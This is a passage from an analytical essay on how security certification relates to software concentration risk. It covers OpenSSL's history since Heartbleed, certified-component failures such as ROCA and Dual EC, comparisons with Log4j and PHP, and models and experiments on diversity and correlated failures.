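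Other AI companies soon appeared in the credits. The June release fixed 18 flaws, and ten of the credits name staff of Anthropic or AISLE, or a firm working with Anthropic. Gaynor alone reported seven. The credits mostly give a person and an employer, not the method, so they cannot prove that a model found each flaw. The credit for the most serious flaw does mention Anthropic's model Claude. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, listed nine more flaws in August, all outside the module, and credited two of them to the security firm Trail of Bits working with OpenAI.

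stack.watch counts 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with 18 in 2025 and 13 in 2024. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the November release fixed one flaw that might let an attacker impersonate a server and another that lets strangers use up a server's memory in its default configuration. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), from the French government's response centre, CERT-FR, warns of three of the 16 flaws.

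Many of these mistakes are old, so more discoveries do not mean that the code is getting worse, but they do put more strain on certification. OpenSSL published at least six sets of security fixes between January and November 2026, while validating a single module took 13 months. So far most of the fixes have been to code that users may update freely. If AI systems start finding flaws inside the boundary at the same rate, users of validated modules will either accumulate workarounds or break the rules more often.

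### The DTLS flaw of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenSSL fixed CVE-2026-84782, the flaw in these records that most closely resembles Heartbleed. Like Heartbleed, it is in the TLS code outside the module and can send pieces of a program's memory to the other side of a connection. It affects DTLS, the variant of TLS for which heartbeats were mainly intended.

When one side of a DTLS connection sends a setup message and gets no reply in time, it sends the message again. It sends long messages in pieces and may have to pause partway through if the network cannot take more data. OpenSSL used the same block of memory, and the same record of its position, for resending messages and for continuing paused ones. If it had sent 3,000 bytes of a long message when it had to repeat a short one, it started reading at byte 3,000 instead of at the beginning of the short message. The other side then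 received mislabeled leftover bytes, and the read could continue past the end of the block into unrelated memory or crash the program.

The flaw affected all the supported OpenSSL series and three older ones, going back to 1.0.2, while Heartbleed affected only the 1.0.1 releases and a test version of 1.0.2. But only software that uses OpenSSL for DTLS is at risk (The Hacker News, *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted*, 2026). Internet calls and some video chat services use DTLS, but ordinary websites, which made up much of Heartbleed's reach, do not.

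Heartbleed was also easier to exploit, because an attacker could trigger it at will. OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can make a program resend a message during a pause, and has reported no attacks.

The flaw was harder to fix for some users. OpenSSL had ended public support for the 3.0 series three weeks earlier, on 7 September, so only customers paying for premium support received a fixed version of 3.0. Other 3.0 users had to move to a newer series.

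Heartbleed remains the only OpenSSL flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The list omits attacks that nobody noticed, but it suggests that disasters on Heartbleed's scale are rare even in a library with dozens of new flaws a year.

### Self-tests that weakened random numbers

A vulnerability table shows how often flaws turn up, but incident reports better explain how certified components fail. Five incidents are especially well documented. Some involved Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate a product against a written set of security claims and a national agency certifies the result.

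| Incident | Certificates involved | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random number flaw in OpenSSL's module (2007) | FIPS 140-2 | New module version |
| Dual EC DRBG (2013) | FIPS 140-2 | Withdrawal of the algorithm |
| ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria, and FIPS 140-2 for some products | New keys or new devices |
| YubiKey FIPS recall (2019) | FIPS 140-2 | New devices |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria, and FIPS 140-2 for some products | New devices |

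In the 2007 and 2019 incidents, the flaw came from the certification requirements. FIPS 140-2 required a module to test itself at startup, and in both products the test left predictable data behind.

The 2007 flaw was in version 1.1.1 of OpenSSL's module, which had received certificate #733 that February. A random number generator needs an unpredictable starting value, called a seed. The module's self-test gave the generator a fixed seed so that it could compare the output with a known answer. Because of a coding error, the module never replaced the test seed with an unpredictable one. The generator's only fresh input was the date and time, which made its first outputs far easier to guess than they should have been.

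The laboratory's known-answer tests could not catch this flaw, because the tester supplies the seed and the generator handled supplied seeds correctly. Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing, a security company, reported the flaw, and OpenSSL announced it in November 2007. The fix, version 1.1.2, needed its own validation. The flaw affected only the FIPS module, so customers who had insisted on validated cryptography were worse off than those who used ordinary OpenSSL.

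*OpenSSL fips object module Vulnerabilities*, a page on a site that collects vulnerability records, lists only one CVE for the old module since 2007 and no public exploit for it. This count is a poor guide to the module's quality. Flaws in OpenSSL's newer modules also have CVEs, but they are listed under OpenSSL, so a search for the module alone would miss them.

The 2019 incident followed the same pattern in hardware. Yubico makes the YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are, and sold a FIPS series mainly to government customers. In March 2019 the company found that the first operations after each start-up used partly predictable numbers, because the memory that held random values still contained some data from the self-test. For one kind of signature, up to 80 of the 256 secret bits could be predictable, and an attacker who collected several such signatures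 might be able to work out the private key.

Nobody can change a YubiKey's internal software after manufacture, so Yubico had to replace the devices. By its account, the corrected version received its FIPS validation on 30 April, and it published its advisory on 13 June. Owners had been using weakened devices for about three months after Yubico found the problem. The ordinary YubiKeys did not have the flaw.

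These two cases show that a certification requirement can add a fault to a product that would otherwise have been safe, a risk that the popular account of Heartbleed leaves out. They are too few to show how often self-tests cause harm.

### A standard that nobody should have used

NIST approved Dual EC DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, in 2006. Its weakness was in the standard, so a laboratory that checked an implementation against the standard would find nothing wrong.

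The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It computes the point sQ and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate. It then computes sP and takes its next secret number from the result. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get sP. That gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything that follows. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. The standard did not explain where its P and Q came from, and nobody else could tell whether their creator had kept d.

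In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the NIST standard that included the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later removed it from the standard. RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE library, so many products used it without their makers having chosen it.

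Marquess explained in *Flaw in Dual EC DRBG (no, not that one)* (2013) that the standard let developers generate their own points, but that anyone who wanted a FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the published ones. Every validated implementation therefore shared the same possible back door. Buying from several vendors does not protect against a fault in the rules they all follow, even if each vendor writes its own code.

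The title of Marquess's message refers to another mistake. OpenSSL had included Dual EC in its module because a sponsor asked for it. In December 2013 the researchers Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green told the project that OpenSSL's version stopped with an error when a program tried to use it normally. It had passed the algorithm tests because they only ran the generator under test conditions. Nobody had complained in the 18 months since the certificate, so evidently nobody was using it. Fixing the mistake would have meant more work with the CMVP for a discredited algorithm, so the project decided to remove the algorithm instead.

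The error was lucky, because a generator that does not run cannot leak anything. But it reflects poorly on the programme, because a laboratory had tested the algorithm and the CMVP had accepted the results, yet the certificate listed a function that no customer could have used.

### Two flaws in the same maker's chips

ROCA and EUCLEAK both came from cryptographic code that Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied with its security chips. Other companies build these chips into identity cards, passports, laptops and login devices and rely on Infineon's certificates when they certify their own products.

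ROCA was a flaw in how the chips created RSA keys. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes, and it is safe only if nobody can work them out from their public product. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that Infineon's primes all had the form kM + (65537^a mod M), where M is the product of many small primes. Infineon apparently chose this form to speed up key generation. The form also left far fewer primes to choose from, and the pattern was detectable in the public key, so anyone could instantly recognise a weak key.

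The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, so an attacker who rented 1,000 cores could finish in about five weeks. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. In Estonia it affected about 750,000 national identity cards, and the government suspended their certificates in November 2017. Many cardholders could update their cards to another type of key, but some products had to be replaced because the faulty code was permanently built into the chip.

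Functional tests were unlikely to find ROCA because the keys encrypted and signed correctly and their factors were prime. Infineon kept its key-generation method secret, so independent cryptographers could not examine it. The researchers found the pattern by collecting large numbers of keys from the chips and analyzing them statistically, which any evaluator could also have done.

EUCLEAK is harder to excuse because evaluators were looking for that kind of flaw. Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed in *EUCLEAK* (2024) that the duration of one step in Infineon's signature code varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker could open a device, record its electromagnetic signals while it signed, and calculate the private key. Roche estimated that the equipment cost around €10,000. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations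 at the highest levels, which include tests against this type of attack.

The FIPS certificates of affected products gave no assurance about non-invasive security, because NIST has set no requirements for it. Common Criteria evaluations did cover it but still missed the flaw.

Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5. Yubico had already moved newer devices to its own cryptographic code, but owners of older ones could not update them. An attacker must first get hold of the device and take it apart, so few people need to worry. But the flaw affected a very large number of products because so many chips contained Infineon's library.

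### What incident reports leave out

All five incidents are failures, and they understate how much certification finds, because flaws that laboratories catch before a product goes on sale don't lead to incident reports. An early NIST survey found that laboratories had discovered security flaws in nearly half of 164 modules during testing, although the survey is more than 20 years old and NIST runs the programme.

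Studies of all certified products avoid some of this bias. The sec-certs researchers, several of them at the Czech university whose laboratory discovered ROCA, collected the public documents for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates and automatically matched products to known CVEs. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues reported in *sec-certs* (2024) that products certified against certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average. This is only a correlation, and makers who accept stricter requirements may be more careful. Automatic matching also makes mistakes, as the sec-certs site's confusion of platform numbers with certificate numbers showed.

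A companion study, *Chain of Trust* (2024), examined how Common Criteria products depend on each other. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped the references among 5,394 certificates and used machine learning to separate real dependencies from passing mentions. They found that at least 10% of certified products, more than 500, relied on just a dozen certified components. Some references were to components whose certificates had already expired.

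ROCA is better evidence that certification can concentrate risk than anything in the Heartbleed record. Under Common Criteria, a card maker that builds on a certified chip can reuse the chip's evaluation instead of paying to repeat it, which gives companies a reason to choose the same few parts. The card and the chip inside it then have separate certificates, but a flaw like ROCA affects both.

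## Comparisons across time and with uncertified software

Certification helped to spread Infineon's flawed code, but plenty of software becomes common without it. Two comparisons help to separate the effect of a certificate from that of popularity. The first is between OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed, since it had a validated module in both periods but very different amounts of money and staff. The second is with Log4j, a logging library, and PHP, a web programming language. Neither had a comparable certificate, and both had flaws that put a huge number of systems at risk at once.

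### OpenSSL before April 2014

In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) describes the OpenSSL of early 2014 as "almost moribund". The project had two main developers, nobody working on the code full time, no release plan, and no policy for handling vulnerabilities. Users had filed almost 1,500 issues that nobody had dealt with.

The OpenSSL Software Foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Even with its sales of support and consulting, its annual gross revenue had never passed $1 million, according to a post by Steve Marquess that *economics of free software* (2014) quotes. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reports that Marquess wanted half a dozen full-time employees instead of the one he had, though Walden counts none.

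The foundation was short of qualified people as well as money. In an essay that Zeus News carried, Marquess wrote that the foundation charged $250 an hour and had about $100,000 of signed contracts that no one was free to work on. At that rate, the contracts amounted to about 400 hours of work.

This shortage is relevant to the idea that validation contributed indirectly to Heartbleed by taking attention away from the TLS code. An article in ACM Queue claimed that the foundation did almost nothing except FIPS-test consulting. If so few people could do the work, time spent on validation left less time for checking libssl. But validation contracts also paid those people, who might otherwise have spent less time on OpenSSL altogether. None of these accounts shows how the developers divided their time.

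### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

After Heartbleed, about 200 donations arrived within days, mostly from individuals. By ITPro's count they came to only $9,000.

Larger sums came from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation started in response to Heartbleed. Companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft funded it to support open-source projects that the internet depends on. It paid for a security audit of OpenSSL and for two people to work on the project full time for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). The Linux Foundation's *answering the call for werner kochs everywhere* names them as Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov. Henson had reviewed the heartbeat code in 2011 and missed the bug, according to Wikipedia's *Heartbleed*.

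The initiative also paid for the team to meet in person in late 2014, when the team drafted a release strategy, a style guide and a security policy. By December the project had 15 members, and four worked full time, two on the initiative's money and two on donations. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change to the code. In 2017 the project began requiring two approvals, one from its management committee.

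The initiative's funding was temporary, but OpenSSL has since found a steadier source. In August 2023, the OpenSSL Software Foundation, by then a non-profit, held the copyrights and trademarks, while a second company, OpenSSL Software Services, sold support and paid the staff. Support contracts had been the main source of income since 2020. Just over 70 of them paid for eight full-time consultants, and some of the new customers in 2023 had signed up because they needed a rebranded FIPS certificate. Even if validation held back work on the TLS code before 2014, by 2023 the income from these customers was helping to pay for work on the whole library.

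### What Walden measured

Walden tested whether the reforms changed the code, using a method called regression discontinuity. It fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it, and takes the gap between the lines at the cutoff as the effect. The equation is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the quantity measured in month t, c is the cutoff, and D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. α is the level just before the cutoff, and τ is the jump at the cutoff. β₁ is the slope before the cutoff, β₂ is the change in slope, and ε is the error. For commits (individual changes to the code), α was about 46 a month and τ about 122, so the monthly number rose to about 169.

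| Measure | Cutoff | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | April 2014 | 46 | 169 |
| Different authors per month | April 2014 | 7 | 21 |
| Program statements | February 2015 | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Deepest nesting of code | February 2015 | 13 levels | 7 levels |

The library shrank because developers deleted support for obsolete platforms and insecure old protocols. It began growing again in 2016 as they added features such as TLS 1.3. They also increased the number of automatic tests from 42 in version 1.0.1 to 152 in version 1.1.1.

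The deleted code and the new tests are more convincing evidence of improvement than the sudden drop in nesting. Walden chose February 2015 as the cutoff for the code measures after seeing sudden changes in the graphs, and the developers reformatted the entire code base that month. Reformatting changes how code is laid out but not what it does, so the drop in nesting may partly reflect how the measuring tool handles layout.

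OpenSSL's vulnerability reports increased while its code was improving. Before Heartbleed, when two people looked after the code, OpenSSL reported an average of four vulnerabilities a year. It reported about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, while a funded team was repairing the code, and about seven a year from 2017 to 2019. Only five of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, and the rest had been there already. Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking.

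Average severity fell too, from 5.6 out of 10 before Heartbleed to 4.2 in the last period. This is better evidence of progress than the count, although people who search harder also find more minor flaws, which would lower the average.

Walden suggests that a project's activity and working practices may predict its security better. One possible sign of good practices is the Core Infrastructure Initiative's badge for projects that meet 66 criteria, such as publishing a process for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenSSL met 62% of the requirements before the reforms and earned the badge in February 2016. But Walden studied one project and interviewed one developer, so the suggestion is untested. The flaws from 1998 to 2000 that AISLE found in January 2026 had also remained in the code after the cleanup, the badge and two outside audits.

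### LibreSSL and BoringSSL

Other programmers thought OpenSSL was beyond repair and made forks, separate projects that start from a copy of the code. Google's fork, BoringSSL, was meant mainly for Android and the Chrome browser. The OpenBSD project, which makes a free operating system, created LibreSSL to improve security and code quality. Both teams began by removing old algorithms and support for various computing environments.

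A fork adds less diversity than people might assume from its new name. Of the 91 OpenSSL flaws reported from 2014 to 2016, 86 were in code that already existed when Heartbleed was disclosed, and both forks started from that code. Each fork would have had those flaws too, except where its developers had already deleted or rewritten the faulty part. The overlap shrinks as the projects diverge, which is why the RSA flaw of 2026 did not affect BoringSSL.

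The two forks also seem to differ in their use of certification. The CMVP's November queue, though an incomplete guide, had entries for Google's BoringCrypto but none with LibreSSL in its name. If LibreSSL has no certificate to reuse, a vendor that needs validated cryptography has a reason to choose OpenSSL or BoringSSL even if it prefers LibreSSL's code. Certification could therefore add to concentration, though none of the evidence shows how many vendors have made this choice.

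### Log4j in 2021

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Developers had built the library into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel whose first review covered Log4j.

Many organisations had never chosen Log4j. It came inside thousands of other software packages, so they had to find each copy before they could repair it. CIO Dive reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about what 16 people work in a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain for perhaps a decade or longer.

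The board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But Verdict reports that an executive at a technology vendor found it hard to accept that a flaw in such a widely used library had done no real damage to critical infrastructure.

### PHP in October 2026

PHP is more common on the web than the vulnerable versions of OpenSSL were in 2014. An estimated 70% of websites use it, including those that run on WordPress or Drupal. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

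Both flaws were in how PHP handles failure. In the first, if a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was still creating a piece of data, PHP left the data half-finished and later treated it as valid. On one common type of server with default settings, an attacker could cause this before any of the website's own code ran. In the second, an error left PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use.

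The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, after the project's first outside security audit in years. The security team found several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. The team couldn't reach the consensus it needed, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

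OpenAI and the security firm Calif each reported on 11 August 2026 that the danger from the PHP flaws was real, and the fix came out 71 days later. OpenSSL published its fix for Heartbleed six days after hearing from Google, but that fix needed only a simple check on the length of a message, while the PHP flaws were in code that nearly every request uses. The PHP developers were not waiting for any laboratory or government reviewer, so uncertified software can also leave its users exposed for a long time.

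The foundation used part of those 71 days to give the fix to large web hosts in advance. This probably prevented many break-ins, according to Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). But Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and, according to the foundation, Chainguard released software containing the fix before the agreed time (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Someone had also tried to exploit the flaws by 17 October, four days before the public release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

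InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that some operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. Users of OpenSSL and Log4j had the same difficulty with those libraries. Network equipment makers, including Cisco and Fortinet, also had to check their products, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*.

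Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might go unpatched. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) reported a version too old to receive updates. Repairs continued after October. A month later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that could again let attackers run code.

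### Reach, repair and harm

The three incidents are hard to rank because nobody measured them in the same way.

| | Heartbleed | Log4j | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS sites vulnerable | Millions of systems | Used by about 70% of websites, vulnerable share unknown |
| Repair | Vulnerable share of popular HTTPS sites fell from 11.5% to 3.1% in eight weeks | Unpatched copies expected for a decade or longer | About half of vulnerable systems may never be patched |
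| Known harm | Several confirmed thefts | Less exploitation than experts predicted | No publicly reported victim by 26 October |

Heartbleed was repaired quickly, at least in part, but 309,197 public web servers were still vulnerable in late June 2014. It also has the clearest record of harm. Besides the theft from Canada's tax agency, attackers used it to get into Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, and exposed 4.5 million patient records. The news site eWeek estimated the total cost at $500 million or more, according to Wikipedia.

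For PHP, there was little evidence of harm five days after the release. Decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attacks had succeeded on another researcher's decoy, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. A security company had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the claim. Much of the disruption came from precautions, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By December the industry was debating whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) raises in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

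Certification doesn't explain why Heartbleed did more known damage than the PHP flaws. Anyone could exploit Heartbleed with one malformed message, whereas Whittaker notes that those flaws were difficult to use. The figures may also change, because victims can take months to discover or disclose a theft. The hospital breach, for example, became public four months after Heartbleed did.

### Popularity without a certificate

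Log4j and PHP show that software use can become concentrated without certification. No rule like FIPS 140 required anyone to use them. Like OpenSSL, they spread because they were free and useful and came with other popular software.

A widely used project can be short of staff without spending any time on validation. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that PHP had only one full-time employee, the same number that Marquess gave for OpenSSL in 2014. The PHP Foundation also pays other people to work on security, so the figure understates PHP's resources. Even so, the similarity weakens the argument that OpenSSL's TLS code was neglected because of FIPS work.

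Certification may add to concentration even if concentration also occurs without it. If a free certificate led some vendors to choose OpenSSL, the effect would be greatest among companies that sell to governments. It would barely show up in comparisons across the whole web, because most website owners never needed validated cryptography.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Log4j and PHP are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to tell how often popular uncertified software fails, or whether certified software fails less. They also do different jobs from a cryptographic library. Too much changed between the incidents for us to isolate one cause. Within a few months after April 2014, OpenSSL got money, staff, stricter reviews and far more attention from researchers. By 2026 both defenders and attackers had AI systems that could find flaws and work out how to exploit them.

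The closest thing to a natural experiment is a gap in OpenSSL's own certification. From version 1.1.0 in 2016 until the module for version 3.0 arrived, the project had no validated module for its newest version. Walden cites internet scans showing that in 2019 OpenSSL was still the most common TLS library on public web servers. If the certificate had been the main reason for OpenSSL's popularity, its use should have fallen. But the scans don't separate versions, and users who needed validation could stay on 1.0.2 until support ended in December 2019, so the gap is weak evidence about the vendors for whom a certificate mattered most.

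## Models and controlled experiments on sharing and diversity

Heartbleed, Log4j and PHP show that one flaw can affect many systems, but they don't show what would have happened in 2014 if web servers had been spread evenly over four TLS libraries. Models and experiments can make that kind of comparison, and they support only part of the claim that sharing concentrates risk. Sharing one component makes it far more likely that everyone fails together, but it does not in itself raise the expected number of victims. Components written by separate teams also have more faults in common than one might expect.

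### The warning about Windows

Eleven years before his essay on Heartbleed, Daniel Geer co-wrote a similar warning about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called Windows a monoculture, like a farm that grows only one crop. Geer later wrote, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

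Their argument depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare server protects a company against a random breakdown, but it protects against an attack on the main server's software only if it runs different software. The report's main examples were Nimda and Slammer, worms that spread between Windows machines without human help. They spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

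Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, so that customers could switch to a competitor and still exchange files with everyone else.

The argument fits OpenSSL only in part. Heartbleed did not let an attacker run code on a server, so the bug could not spread by itself like a worm. TLS also already had the open interfaces that the report recommended. A browser using NSS can connect to a server using OpenSSL, yet most servers used OpenSSL anyway. Published standards make diversity possible, but people may still all choose the same free library.

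The 2003 report also argued that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. It estimated that Windows contained four to six times as much code and assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size. The figure came from this rule of thumb, not from a count of flaws, and it did not depend on how many people used Windows.

The report's publisher, a computer industry association, had campaigned against Microsoft during the government's antitrust case, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Some readers who shared the authors' view doubted their argument. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but called the report and the press coverage "strangely unsatisfactory".

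Cost is a more serious objection. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of writing N independent versions of a program at about N times the cost of one. Each version also needs maintenance. If OpenSSL's two main developers before Heartbleed had split their time evenly among four libraries, each library would have had half of one developer's time.

Microsoft found a cheaper way to diversify its software. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (CIO Insight, 2006) reports the company's announcement that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make it harder for worms and viruses to attack. Such techniques typically load the same program at a different place in each computer's memory, so an attack that relies on an exact location fails on most machines. This would not have stopped Heartbleed, because the attacker did not need to know where anything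 was in memory.

### A model with 1,000 operators

A simple model illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of diversity. Suppose 1,000 operators all use one component, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, meaning one that makes every operator using it fail. The expected number of failures, averaged over many repetitions, is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, but in any single repetition either no operators fail or all 1,000 do.

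If the operators are instead divided equally among four components, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number of victims is still 50, because each component contributes 0.05 × 250 = 12.5. The chance that at least one component is flawed rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, but a flaw in one component affects only 250 operators. The chance that all four are flawed is 0.05⁴, which is 0.000625%, or one in 160,000.

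Each of the four components also needs its own testing. If the total budget stays the same, each gets a quarter of it, and its chance of a serious flaw might rise to 10%. The expected number of victims then doubles to 100, and the chance that everyone fails is 0.01%.

| | One component at 5% | Four components at 5% | Four components at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that somebody fails | 5% | 18.5% | 34.4% |
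| Chance that at least half fail | 5% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Chance that everyone fails | 5% | 0.000625% | 0.01% |

Whether four poorly tested components are safer than a single good one depends heavily on what counts as a disaster. The four are 500 times safer if a disaster means that every operator fails, but slightly less safe if it means that at least half of them fail.

### What the assumptions do

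The expected number of victims is the right measure only if each victim's loss doesn't depend on how many others there are. Large failures can harm each victim more, as when Heartbleed overloaded the companies that issue TLS certificates. If total harm grew with the square of the number of victims, four components would do less harm than one as long as each of the four had less than about a 14% chance of a flaw.

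The 10% figure assumes that people who share a component also pool their money to test it. OpenSSL's users mostly didn't do this before Heartbleed. If every user leaves the upkeep to the others, a shared component may be tested no better than each of four separate ones, in which case this argument for sharing fails.

In the model, operators also have no incentive to create diversity themselves. An operator has a 5% risk whether it shares a component with 999 others or with 249, so it gains nothing by paying extra for an unusual one. Society benefits from diversity because some of its systems keep running, which is a reason for a government to step in, as Geer and colleagues wanted. Some organisations would even lose from diversity. If a company sends the same secrets to partners in all four groups, and a failure at any of them exposes the secrets, its risk rises from 5% to 18.5%.

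The chance of total failure is tiny almost entirely because the model assumes that flaws are independent. Suppose that one percentage point of each component's 5% chance of failure comes from a cause that all four share, such as a mistake in a standard or in code that they all copied. The expected number of victims is still 50, but the chance that everyone fails rises to about 1%, which is 1,600 times as high. OpenSSL's forks, for example, share code copied from OpenSSL. An attacker can also combine separate flaws. The Nimda worm could spread in any of five ways, so a similar worm could carry a different attack for each component.

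Showing that two very reliable programs fail independently is hard because they would almost never fail together under observation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure in life-critical software. Experiments on less reliable programs can still disprove that assumption.

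### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers had a practical reason to want such an experiment, because N-version programming needs separately written programs to fail separately. In this method, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and accepts the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, with two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings and a mechanism that disconnected them if they disagreed. Spreading operators over four libraries also needs the programs to fail separately, although each operator runs only one library.

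The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers gave the students the same specification and 15 worked examples, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that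 testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

They used each program's own failure rate, p, to calculate how often programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The chance that no program fails on a given input is then the product of all the values of 1 − p. They added the chance that exactly one program fails and subtracted the total from 1 to get the chance that two or more fail together. Their figures imply about 126 such inputs in a million, but they found 1,255, about ten times as many.

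The gap is even wider when more programs fail together. If the programs kept these failure rates but failed independently, three or more would fail together on less than one input in a million. In the experiment, they did so on 704 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Programs from the two universities often failed together, so the students had not simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Some of their mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in close cases because computers round numbers.

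Diversity still made failure about 17 times rarer. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a later paper by the researchers, reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been only about 0.000001, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the reliability of the groups.

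### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two people work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

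If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, programs written by people who never speak to each other will therefore still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the other 1%. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. In this example, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

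Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Their explanation is that people who write tests probably overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, giving every vendor the same certification tests would remove the unusual faults but leave many of the shared ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

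Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming with too few acceptance tests, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which any two rarely contained the same fault.

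Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. This matters because two programs can fail on the same input for unrelated reasons. After development, the UCLA programs averaged slightly more faults than those written by Knight and Leveson's students, 1.8 compared with 1.6, so the students' work was not obviously worse.

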